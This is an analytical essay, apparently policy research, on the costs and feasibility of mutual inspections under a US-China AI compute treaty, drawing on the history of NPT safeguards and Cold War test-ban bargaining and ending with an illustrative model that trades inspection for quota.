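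Suppose inspectors found that China had two million chips, that a fifth of them wore out each year, and that its factories could make 300,000 replacements a year. Without imports, the stock would shrink by 100,000 in the first year. An American official who knew those numbers could predict when a tighter export rule would begin to hurt China, and a Chinese official could no longer credibly claim that China didn't need Nvidia's chips.

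A high count could help China by suggesting that the controls had failed. Beijing presumably has a better idea than Washington of what a count would show, so American officials might take a refusal to allow one as a sign of shortage.

The origins of the chips are even more sensitive. By Juniewicz's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors would want serial numbers to check that the same chips weren't being moved from building to building ahead of them. But American prosecutors could then use Nvidia's sales records to trace a chip in China to its first buyer, and from there to the people who diverted it. An amnesty for the Chinese owners wouldn't help much unless it also covered the middlemen abroad. The United States has no comparable secret, because its companies buy their chips legally.

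Disclosing locations would matter less than one might expect, because outsiders can already see a good deal. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. The analysts used satellite pictures of cooling-tower fans and, in one case, parked cars to work out when buildings had started operating. A local government notice helped them date another. They estimate that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and they name the chip models it probably uses.

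Smaller sites are harder to find in both countries. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the world's AI chips, although it had traced most of the chips to an owner. Epoch AI had looked only for large facilities. If either country disclosed a complete list of addresses, its rival would therefore learn a lot from it, unless the rival's intelligence agencies already knew them.

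China's sites may be harder to replace than American ones, but it isn't clear that losing one would cost China a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, or roughly 8% of what the United States had at the end of 2025. Horinger has about 4% of what China had. (Both percentages are too high for today, because the totals have grown, and China may have larger sites that analysts haven't found.)

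Huawei would need about a month of production, at its expected 2026 output, to replace the chips at Horinger, while Nvidia could replace those at Colossus 2 in two or three weeks. The difference would be larger if the United States also cut off Huawei's supplies, since Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. However, China has many other large buildings. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counted 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres there in 2023, although many of these were probably not built for AI.

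A more serious worry for Beijing is that inspections would reveal who else uses the data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that armed forces will object to a rival knowing where all their chips are, while ordinary businesses may not mind. In China, military and commercial computing may be hard to separate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes military groups, set up in 2018, that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. They have been active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. These groups are evidence of close ties between companies and the military, but they don't show that the two share data centres.

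If they do share them, or if the security services run surveillance on the same machines, a visit to count chips might expose something the government considers essential to its survival. As in Iraq, inspectors could come across it without looking for it.

### A Chinese complaint about one-way transparency

A Chinese commentary on US export controls gives some idea of how Chinese scholars might react to inspections. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule that would have required buyers worldwide to seek licences for AI chips, with stricter conditions for larger orders. It withdrew the draft in March. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the review of orders of more than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips as a "largely one-way transparency requirement". The commentary relies on press reports of the draft.

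Applicants would have had to disclose what their data centre was for, how they made money, who rented their compute and even the architecture of their models. The commentary adds that American officials might have claimed the right to enter data centres abroad and read the operating logs. A company might have lost its customers' trust by disclosing who they were, but it would probably have lost its chip supply if it refused.

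The draft rule covered companies buying American chips, whereas a treaty would give China the same inspection rights in Tennessee as the United States got in Inner Mongolia. The complaint would still apply if those equal rights gave the two sides very unequal knowledge. A count might do that, because American inspectors would learn how large China's shortage was, while Chinese inspectors would mostly confirm what they had already read.

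Epoch AI's public data are more detailed for the United States than for China. They track American owners of AI chips by company but put all Chinese buyers into a single category. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Chinese inspectors who counted American chips would improve on these figures but would be unlikely to find anything very surprising.

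### What the United States could lose from checks on workloads

What public data don't contain is the models themselves or the methods for training them. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, and training and user data as the industry's most sensitive information. (Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

Stealing a model's weights is much quicker than training them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in less than 15 minutes, even if training it had occupied 100,000 chips for months. If China stole such a model, it would have one that its own quota might never have let it train, and this would harm the United States more than any count of its chips could.

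American companies have more to lose from inspections because the best American models are ahead of their Chinese rivals, and many Chinese companies already publish their models' weights. An American inspector who saw one of those published models running would learn little beyond what anyone can download. Chinese companies keep some models and methods private, but for now they have less that an American company would want to steal.

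Asia Society's analysts report that Chinese researchers want access to AI systems to assess their safety, and that American officials can easily see such requests as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The subject is harder to discuss because of American complaints about Chinese theft of intellectual property and about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

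American companies would probably resist too. The Fudan commentary notes that the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed a bill in Congress that would have required chips to report their location, calling its tracking requirements impractical. According to Asia Society, many in the AI industry are uncomfortable even with letting their own government test models in a voluntary, classified process. Inspectors working partly on China's behalf would presumably be less welcome. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the call for tools to pace AI development, so their objections might be to particular methods.

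Chinese companies also have secrets to protect, and don't always share them with their own government. Asia Society reports that they have resisted the government's early efforts to inventory their data. But Beijing can probably put more pressure on them than Washington can on American companies, which can lobby, go to court and turn to allies in Congress.

The United States does not keep its military and commercial computing entirely separate either. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Since 2024 the government's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment. A treaty could exempt buildings used only for classified work, but either country could then hide chips in them.

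Access to staff and software has a less predictable effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses requiring high-risk organisations to keep records of important activities, hand over some of those records on request and submit research results for review before publication. Inspectors might also test models before release. The leading state would lose more if the records revealed a better training method.

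But a single conversation can also expose a trailing state's weaknesses. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang, the head of DeepSeek, to examine how well Huawei's systems work in practice and how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware. An inspector with the right to interview engineers could also ask follow-up questions.

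Daley adds that the leading state might dislike monitoring of any kind because it could warn the rival. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting advantage, warning the rival would make that advantage harder to obtain. The leader would therefore have little reason to provide a warning that the trailing state would welcome. This argument is weaker if the leader doubts that its lead will last.

### How the problems feed one another

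Daley mainly argues that trying to solve one verification problem can make another worse. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them. A company that fears leaks restricts the data it provides. The other side then has more doubt about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the company's fear of leaks.

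Suppose a data centre reports its electricity use every hour. Inspectors can match the readings to the declared work, but a rival's analysts can also see when the company starts a large experiment and when it abandons one. The company therefore insists on reporting only a monthly total. If inspectors can estimate the declared work from that total only to within 5%, the whole data centre could do 36 hours of undeclared work in a 30-day month without being detected. The inspectors might then ask for the computers' own logs, which reveal far more than the hourly readings did.

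An AI system that finds signs of a hidden training run in power data may also find signs of a company's research schedule, especially if it combines the power data with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data in ten years with much better tools. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

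Domestic politics keeps the demand for access growing. Opponents of a treaty can point to any remaining doubt and insist on a stricter standard of verification, which takes more access to meet. As Gallagher found with nuclear weapons, no technical result determines when the doubt is small enough.

Daley gives a persuasive account of what could go wrong, but doesn't show that it must. Better analysis might let inspectors collect less data for the same confidence, and negotiators could stop once both sides were confident enough. The INF Treaty's negotiators managed this with their X-ray scanner. Daley's example also requires monitors to know what chips are doing. Checking a quota on chip holdings would require much less of the data that companies most want to protect, so the feedback should be weaker.

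### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Evidence of a state's compliance should be technically and institutionally separable from its other secrets, so that nobody has to rely on inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Checking serial numbers is a simple hypothetical example. Inspectors need to know that each chip is on the declared list and hasn't been counted twice, but not who first bought it. China could supply the list in a code that only it could read. A sealed device, built by both sides, would read the number inside each chip, apply the code and show the inspector only whether the result was on the list and hadn't already been counted. American prosecutors would then get no serial numbers to trace. China would still worry that the device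 secretly stored the numbers, and the United States would worry that it would approve any chip.

Even very short answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. Suppose a device reports only whether a site has more than a certain number of chips, and inspectors choose the number. By halving the range of possible totals each time, they could find the exact total with at most 20 questions at any site with up to a million chips.

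Combining sources has a similar effect. Horinger gained about 40,000 H100-equivalents when a new building opened in August. If China had declared only its national total, and that had risen by 100,000 the same month, American analysts would have known to look for another 60,000 elsewhere. Daley therefore wants experts to test how much a method leaks when questions are repeated and when the results are combined with other data, and to limit how long anyone may keep the results.

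Some technical proposals are designed to meet this standard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a data centre's traffic as hashes. If inspectors challenged any of the data, it would go to a facility that checks compliance without revealing it. The design uses passive splitters in the optical cables, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. A demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, according to the paper.

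Inspections may not have to reveal locations either. Besides the timed replies that Scher and Thiergart discuss, *Verification for International AI Governance* describes hardware that inspectors could monitor closely without knowing exactly where it was. That would remove some of the danger to China, but it would make it harder for inspectors to visit and check that the hardware was genuine.

The idea has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls for researchers in both countries to work out independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. But Dong is writing about safety tests on models, and Chinese officials may worry more about revealing where their chips came from.

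Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. No treaty device can limit what an intelligence agency works out from its other sources.

### How identical rules could have unequal costs

Until such methods work, a treaty could give both countries the same inspection rights and still expose one of them much more. If inspectors may count chips, read serial numbers and record addresses, China reveals its supply routes and removes any doubt about its chip shortage, while the United States reveals comparatively little. If they may examine training runs, the United States risks exposing its best models, while China's are further behind and often already public.

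China would therefore lose more from inspections to check a quota on chip holdings, while the United States would lose more from inspections to check a cap on the size of training runs. China might prefer the cap for that reason, but it would then have to accept that the United States could use its much larger stock of chips for everything else.

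## Why did most states accept the unequal inspections of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sets different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons. Under Article III, a state without nuclear weapons must put all its nuclear material under safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of it goes into weapons. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. They may keep their weapons, and inspectors see only the civilian sites these states offer. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

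Almost every other country has accepted this arrangement, so the NPT is the largest precedent for inspections that fall mainly on the weaker side.

### Fears of espionage and lost business

In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Goldschmidt, then chairman of the IAEA's board, called inspection one of the hardest clauses for the non-nuclear states to accept. West Germany, Japan and Italy had lost the Second World War and feared that the victors, who remained free of restrictions, would also beat them in the market for nuclear power.

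The best record of the states' objections is the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a formerly secret history of the negotiations. Much of the worry about espionage concerned communist inspectors. In October 1966 French officials feared that IAEA inspections in Western Europe would let in spies from the East, and the American ambassador in Bonn soon expected the West Germans to say the same. William Foster, who led the American negotiators, told West German Foreign Minister Willy Brandt that a government could object to inspectors' nationalities. Vice President Hubert Humphrey told Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger that the danger was exaggerated because most of the information had already been published.

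The West Germans also wanted inspectors to see less. Their disarmament commissioner suggested that safeguards should follow only the flow of nuclear material, and Foster agreed that they should apply only to the material. When the West German science minister asked whether machines could do some of the inspecting, Foster thought the idea had possibilities. He added that two men had needed only two days to inspect an American reactor. The United States later put a paragraph on automated safeguards into the draft preamble. Engineers who design network taps for data centres are working on much the same problem of how to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors see.

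Commercial fears were harder to answer because they came from the inequality itself. Canada worried that it would have to admit inspectors while its competitors would not. A senior Italian diplomat expected investors to move their nuclear projects to France, where they would not be inspected.

### The dispute over Euratom

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had inspectors from Euratom, the atomic energy organisation they shared with France. They wanted Euratom's checks to count under the treaty, but the Soviet Union refused because members of one military alliance would be inspecting each other. Egypt's representative said that non-aligned countries could never accept IAEA inspectors if Western Europe inspected itself.

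In early 1967 the United States proposed to let the IAEA verify Euratom's work. If the two organisations did not reach an agreement within three years, IAEA inspections would begin automatically. Euratom firmly opposed this clause, which diplomats called the "guillotine", and the Americans dropped it from their draft. By November the American negotiator Adrian Fisher suspected that Bonn wanted no IAEA inspectors at all in the Euratom countries. He told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the United States could not defend that position, because doing so would tell the world that the West opposed inspection.

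Ambiguous wording eventually settled the matter. Non-nuclear states could make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members without being named in the text. The Soviet Union had suggested the phrase in September 1967. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents, Moscow accepted the rest of the American draft in January 1968.

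### Johnson's offer

In February 1967 American officials suggested that the United States could make inspections more acceptable by inviting inspections of its own nuclear activities. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson announced that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The U.S. Department of State recorded that Brandt called Johnson's announcement a significant step towards equality.

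Goldschmidt thought the American and British offer to accept inspections was mostly a psychological gesture. The two countries would decide for themselves what to exempt, and he doubted that the IAEA would spend much money inspecting the rest. He compared them to a traveller who may choose which suitcase to show the customs officer. American officials had decided in March to leave out their enrichment plants, so that inspectors would not spread the technology. The Soviet Union said it would not make such an offer under any circumstances.

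The offer probably helped, but it did not end the dispute. The clearest evidence that it helped is Canada's statement in September that it would reconsider its objections if the Americans and British publicly accepted inspection. But at a NATO meeting four days after Johnson's speech, West Germany asked for more assurances and Italy still would not support any of the three drafts under discussion. Article III could not be completed until the Soviet Union made its concession in January. The formal agreement that opened American sites took effect only in 1980, years after West Germany, Italy and Japan had ratified the treaty.

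### The model agreement of 1971

Article III left the details of inspection to later agreements between each state and the IAEA. In 1970 and 1971 a committee of the IAEA's board wrote a model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153. According to the American non-profit NTI, under this model a state measures its nuclear material and reports to the IAEA what it has received, produced, shipped and lost. Inspectors then check the reports.

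The model agreement answered most of the West German and Japanese complaints. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the accounts and agreed "strategic points", where they can measure the material or its movement. The agency must request only the information it needs and protect commercial secrets. A government can reject individual inspectors and insist that the agency study its most sensitive design documents on the government's own premises.

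The agreement also limits how much routine inspection a state must put up with. It allows 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is

30 × √E

where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, roughly in kilograms for plutonium. (The maximum never falls below 450.) A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium can therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days, and one four times as large up to 1,800. A compute treaty could include a similar limit, so that a government would know before signing how many days foreigners could spend in its data centres.

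West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after the IAEA had agreed on a model for safeguards agreements and Euratom had negotiated its own version. The timing suggests that the limits on inspection mattered to them, although each government also had to win over domestic opponents of the treaty.

### What the IAEA inspects today

By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA, and only three non-nuclear parties to the NPT lacked the agreement that Article III requires. The IAEA had 12 inspectors in 1967, when Foster was negotiating the treaty. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 inspections and other visits to more than 1,300 facilities.

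All five nuclear powers have now made voluntary offers to accept inspections, including the Soviet Union, which changed its mind in the 1980s. China made its offer in 1988, four years before it joined the treaty, and has let inspectors into a centrifuge plant in Shaanxi province. But these inspections are a small part of the IAEA's work. The treaty allows nuclear powers to make bombs, so the inspections can't show that they aren't making them. For 2024, the agency concluded only that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had remained in peaceful use.

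### The Additional Protocol

Under the model agreement, inspectors visit only agreed points, so they will probably miss a secret plant elsewhere. Iraq worked on a bomb before the Gulf War while it was an NPT member under full safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which states report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material.

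By June 2025, 144 states had brought an additional protocol into force, including India and the five nuclear powers, whose versions contain exemptions. For the other 138, the protocol lets the IAEA look for evidence that a country has no hidden nuclear material. This takes a long time. According to an EU statement, the agency has concluded that 75 of these states have none and is still evaluating the other 63.

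Another 47 states with safeguards agreements have no Additional Protocol in force. Some have hardly any nuclear material, but others object to accepting more inspection while the nuclear powers keep their privileges. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out accepting further restrictions until those powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also guards its technology. In 2004 it refused to give inspectors a full view of its centrifuges, and the IAEA agreed to check the plant without one. Egypt's main objection is that Israel remains outside the NPT.

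These refusals show how a bargain over unequal inspections can become harder to improve. When the IAEA asked for more, states that had accepted the first set of inspections could point to an unkept promise.

### Why governments signed

America's allies probably accepted the inspections mainly because the United States protected them. West Germany did not need its own bomb as long as the United States would defend it, and 7,000 American warheads were stationed on its territory. The Johnson administration repeatedly assured the West German government that the treaty would not affect those weapons or NATO's nuclear planning.

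India had no such ally. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told a Canadian diplomat that with China and Pakistan nearby, India had to keep the option of making nuclear weapons. Canada warned that India could lose economic aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign, but this did not change her mind.

| Country | Main objections | When it joined |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Espionage, commercial disadvantage, Euratom's future | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
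| Italy | "Second-class status", advantages for France | Signed 1969, ratified 1975 |
| Japan | Unequal duties, inspection of whole facilities | Signed 1970, ratified 1976 |
| Australia | Doubts about American protection in an uncertain region | Signed 1970, ratified 1973 |
| Brazil | Sovereignty, the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions | 1998 |
| India | China's weapons, no equal limits on the nuclear powers | Never |

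Alliance protection was not always enough to persuade a state to ratify the treaty. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, doubted that the Americans would provide nuclear weapons if a nuclear power attacked his country. Australia ratified only after a Labor government, which was less worried about such threats, took office.

The second reason was access to civilian nuclear technology. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Goldschmidt considered it essential to West Germany, Japan and Italy. Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under safeguards. In April 1967 Rusk promised Brandt reactor fuel on that condition. A country that wanted to build a nuclear industry on imported fuel therefore had a reason to accept inspectors. The United States has similar leverage over countries that need its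 AI chips, though Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests this leverage may not work well on China.

Many governments also wanted their neighbours inspected. Poland and Czechoslovakia offered in 1966 to accept IAEA safeguards if West Germany did. Pakistan would not sign the treaty without India, and Italy worried about being surrounded by countries that stayed out of it. The nuclear powers were exempt, but inspections were largely reciprocal among the non-nuclear states, and a neighbour's secret bomb was often a more immediate danger to them than the nuclear powers' arsenals.

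The disarmament promise in Article VI was a weaker reason to sign. Mexico was the first government to propose a separate article on disarmament, but Goldschmidt wrote that the nuclear powers had removed anything binding from it. Governments could see that in the text. The article may have made the treaty easier to defend at home, and it gave governments grounds to complain later.

Some states had little choice. The Soviet Union controlled the nuclear activities of most of its allies and was willing to open those activities to inspection if West Germany was inspected too. Goldschmidt also described the great powers constantly pressuring non-nuclear states in the last stages of the talks. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many governments thought the treaty was a good bargain.

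### A grievance that has lasted

Non-nuclear states met in Geneva in August 1968, just after the treaty opened for signature, and Goldschmidt described the atmosphere as bitter and resentful. At review conferences held about every five years, these states have kept pressing the nuclear powers on disarmament. Meanwhile, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired, and China's arsenal is growing.

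The latest review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributed the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over single regional issues, so these failures are not good evidence that unequal inspection is destroying the treaty. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

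The treaty has nonetheless held up better than its origins might suggest. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, only five more had built them by 2008, and one of those, South Africa, had given its weapons up. Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Etel Solingen, whom the archive cites, argues that leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more. Either way, states can keep to an unequal arrangement for more than fifty years even if they resent it.

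### Would the precedent hold between rivals?

Most of the states that accepted unequal inspection were not rivals of the United States. West Germany and Japan were under its protection, and many poorer countries had no prospect of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had some of the strongest security reasons to want one, never joined the treaty. If China accepted closer inspection than the United States in a compute treaty, it would do so without the American protection that West Germany had.

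West Germany's case is still of some use, because it accepted inspectors from the IAEA, to which its rival, the Soviet Union, belonged. Goldschmidt thought Moscow's main aim in the negotiation was to check on the Germans. But West Germany could turn down inspectors it distrusted, and the model agreement restricted where the others went. Britain also pointed out that Euratom's potential friends had a majority on the IAEA's board. China might accept some of the same protections, but it would want to be sure that America's friends did not control the inspecting body.

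Iran is a more discouraging example. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that the IAEA had inspected for years. A year later the IAEA (2026) said that it could carry out its safeguards duties in Iran only at the Bushehr power station, and that it had not verified Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. Both attackers had extensive intelligence, so they may have learned little from inspections about where to aim. But a Chinese official deciding whether to declare data centres would notice that inspection had not protected the Iranian plants.

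China is a privileged party to the NPT. It joined as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and it chooses which of its sites to open to inspectors. It has also criticised one-sided demands for openness about its nuclear forces for decades. Chinese negotiators would understand very well what it means to have fewer privileges under such a treaty, and they would probably resist it more than Italy did.

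Johnson's offer is the part of the precedent that could apply most directly to AI. The United States could offer to let inspectors count the chips in its own data centres, and would give up relatively little by doing so. This would be worth more to China than Johnson's offer was to Goldschmidt only if it included sites that the United States had not picked itself.

### AI proposals modelled on the treaty

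Several proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear system, but they differ on who should be inspected. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. That would nearly reverse the inequality of the NPT, because the leading American companies would be among the first to cross the threshold, while countries with little AI would see few inspectors.

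*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under this plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. The main burden on members would be regulation by their own governments, while non-members would risk losing access to hardware.

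Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to the fissile material in a bomb and want governments to track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. This aim comes closest to the original purpose of the NPT, which was to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. They rely on the threat of sabotage to bring about inspections between the United States and China.

If negotiators copied the NPT, they would probably recognise both the United States and China as AI powers and inspect everyone else. That might appeal to Beijing, and it could help monitor data centres in countries such as Malaysia where Chinese companies rent chips. Those countries, like the non-nuclear states of 1968, depend on others for the technology and might accept inspection to get it. But this treaty would leave the two main rivals largely uninspected, so neither could tell whether the other was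 keeping to its quota.

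## Can a state trade closer inspection for a larger quota?

If the United States and China inspected each other, the state that revealed more could reasonably ask for something in return, and a larger quota would be an obvious choice. There seems to be no clear precedent for such an exchange. But a related idea, that a treaty needs more inspection when it allows fewer weapons, is more than sixty years old.

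### Wiesner's curve

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that the fewer weapons states are permitted, the more inspection is required. He set this out in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. If two states may each keep several hundred missiles, a few hidden ones hardly matter, so inspectors need only notice a large secret build-up. But if neither may keep any, a state that hides ten has a monopoly. Specialists came to call this relationship between inspection and permitted weapons the Wiesner curve.

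Wiesner supposed that each side kept 200 missiles in concrete shelters. He estimated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles to have a 90% chance of reducing the other side's 200 to ten. A cheater would have to build 800 in secret, so even modest inspections would probably reveal the cheating. At the same rate of five missiles per target, a cheater under a treaty that allowed each side 20 missiles would need to hide only 80.

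In 1960, outside estimates of how much nuclear material a country had produced could be wrong by the equivalent of 50 to 500 large weapons. Wiesner therefore wanted each side to keep between 100 and 400 such weapons at first, and to cut further as inspectors gained experience. The Soviet Union protected its bases by keeping their locations secret, so it wanted a lot of disarmament before it admitted many inspectors, while Western governments wanted nearly perfect inspection before they disarmed. Wiesner hoped his plan would ease both sides' fears. With generous limits, they could start with few inspectors.

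Coe and Vaynman likewise expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero. Lower limits also pose practical problems. Slides from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, suggest that verifying a limit of 1,000 weapons may be straightforward with methods like New START's. At a limit of a few hundred, inspectors would have to count warheads instead of missiles, and more countries would have to take part.

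Compute quotas would be well above zero, which helps. But 200 secure missiles can deter an attack even if the other side has hidden a few dozen more, whereas every hidden chip adds to a rival's computing power.

### Three inspections or seven

A ban on nuclear tests sets the limit at zero, where Wiesner's curve calls for the most inspection. For years the superpowers tried to agree on how many times a year foreigners could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year and the United States 20, according to a chronology in Time. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

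After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told Kennedy in a letter of 19 December 1962 that he would no longer oppose all inspections, but that his government would accept only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States lowered its demand to ten and then to seven. In March 1963 the Harvard Crimson reported the American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests smaller than five kilotons. American officials could not agree on how many inspections they needed, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

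Wiesner, by then at the White House, looked for a way round the deadlock. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he told Kennedy that officials had considered settling for five or six inspections, but that nothing suggested Moscow would agree. He pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two remote places with few military secrets, the Kurile Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and ask for two more, usable only in the Kuriles. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere, and that three extra inspections covering both places would be about as good as six.

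He also suggested five-year totals of 15 inspections for the whole country and ten for the Kuriles. The Soviets had objected that the Americans might use up a pooled total in one year and then break the treaty, so he added yearly limits of four and three, respectively. Together, these would still have allowed seven inspections in a single year, the number Washington wanted. The American and British ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev another pooled total in April 1963. A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the total at 30 inspections over seven years.

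The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. The Western powers had long preferred such a ban to a wider one without strict controls. According to ADST (2016), which collects interviews with American diplomats, the three governments signed the treaty 21 days after talks opened in Moscow. Each could detect the others' atmospheric tests without visiting their territory, but both superpowers went on testing underground.

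A compute treaty could likewise leave out whatever requires the most intrusive inspection. It might cover only data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, most of which satellites can find. But a state could then fill any number of smaller buildings with chips, so the ratio written in the treaty would do little to limit how much compute each side had.

Wiesner's own idea is more promising. A treaty might allow many inspections at commercial data centres and only a few elsewhere, so that most visits exposed little of military value. However, Soviet officials couldn't choose where earthquakes happened, whereas a government can choose where to put its chips and would presumably hide them where inspectors could seldom go.

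### Putting a price on exposure

The following illustration adds the cost of lost secrecy to the earlier model of acceptable ratios. All its numbers are invented.

The leading state has a quota of 70 units of compute. Each state fears that the other has hidden capacity of *h*. As before, the leading state insists on at least 2:1 even if its rival cheats, so the trailing state's quota can be at most

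35 − *h*

The trailing state again accepts no more than 4:1, but it now also regards its exposure to inspectors as equivalent to losing *e* units of compute. Its quota must therefore be at least

(70 + *h*)/4 + *e*

Closer inspection lowers *h* and raises *e*.

| Inspection | *h* | *e* | Smallest quota the trailing state accepts | Largest quota the leading state allows | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
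| Light | 15 | 0 | 21.25 | 20 | No |
| Medium | 8 | 3 | 22.5 | 27 | Yes |
| Heavy | 2 | 18 | 36 | 33 | No |
| Heavy, with less revealing technology | 2 | 6 | 24 | 33 | Yes |

Light inspection fails because each state fears that the other could hide too much capacity. Heavy inspection removes most of that fear, but the trailing state wants 18 extra units in return, more than the leading state will give. Under medium inspection, both states would accept a quota ratio between 2.6:1 and 3.1:1. If better technology reduced the harm from exposure under heavy inspection, so that the trailing state wanted only 6 extra units, the range of acceptable quotas would be twice as wide as under medium inspection.

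The trade is possible in principle, because the trailing state can raise the largest quota its rival will allow from 20 to 33 by accepting heavy inspection instead of light. Whether the trailing state gains depends on *e*. Each unit of hidden capacity that inspectors rule out widens the range by 1.25 units, and each unit of exposure narrows it by one. Heavy inspection can produce a deal only if *e* is 15 or less.

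The leading state's quota doesn't have to be 70, either. If both states keep the same attitudes to ratios, a deal becomes possible once the leading state's quota reaches

5*h* + 4*e*

The required quota is 75 for light inspection, 52 for medium and 82 for heavy. If exposure did no harm, the figures would be 75, 40 and 10, and closer inspection would always permit lower limits, as Wiesner expected. With exposure included, heavy inspection requires the largest quota. Under the formula, raising the leading state's quota to 80 would make light inspection workable, with the trailing state's quota anywhere from 23.75 to 25. But the treaty would then restrain AI development less, which may defeat its purpose.

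### The trouble with *e*

Nobody has measured *e*, for China or any other state. Only the inspected government knows roughly what it is hiding, and it has good reason to exaggerate *e*. In the last row of the table, a trailing state whose real *e* is 6 could say that it was 15 and insist on a quota of 33 instead of 24, but if it said 16, it would lose the deal.

The leading state can also distort the bargaining by demanding more inspection than it needs. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 book, gives an example from the SALT I talks. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, wrote that President Nixon had told the American delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse.

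Some kinds of exposure may be unacceptable to a state however large a quota it is offered. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help to overthrow him, and it is hard to imagine that any number of extra missiles would have made up for that. If Chinese leaders thought that inspections threatened their hold on power, a larger quota would not persuade them to accept inspections.

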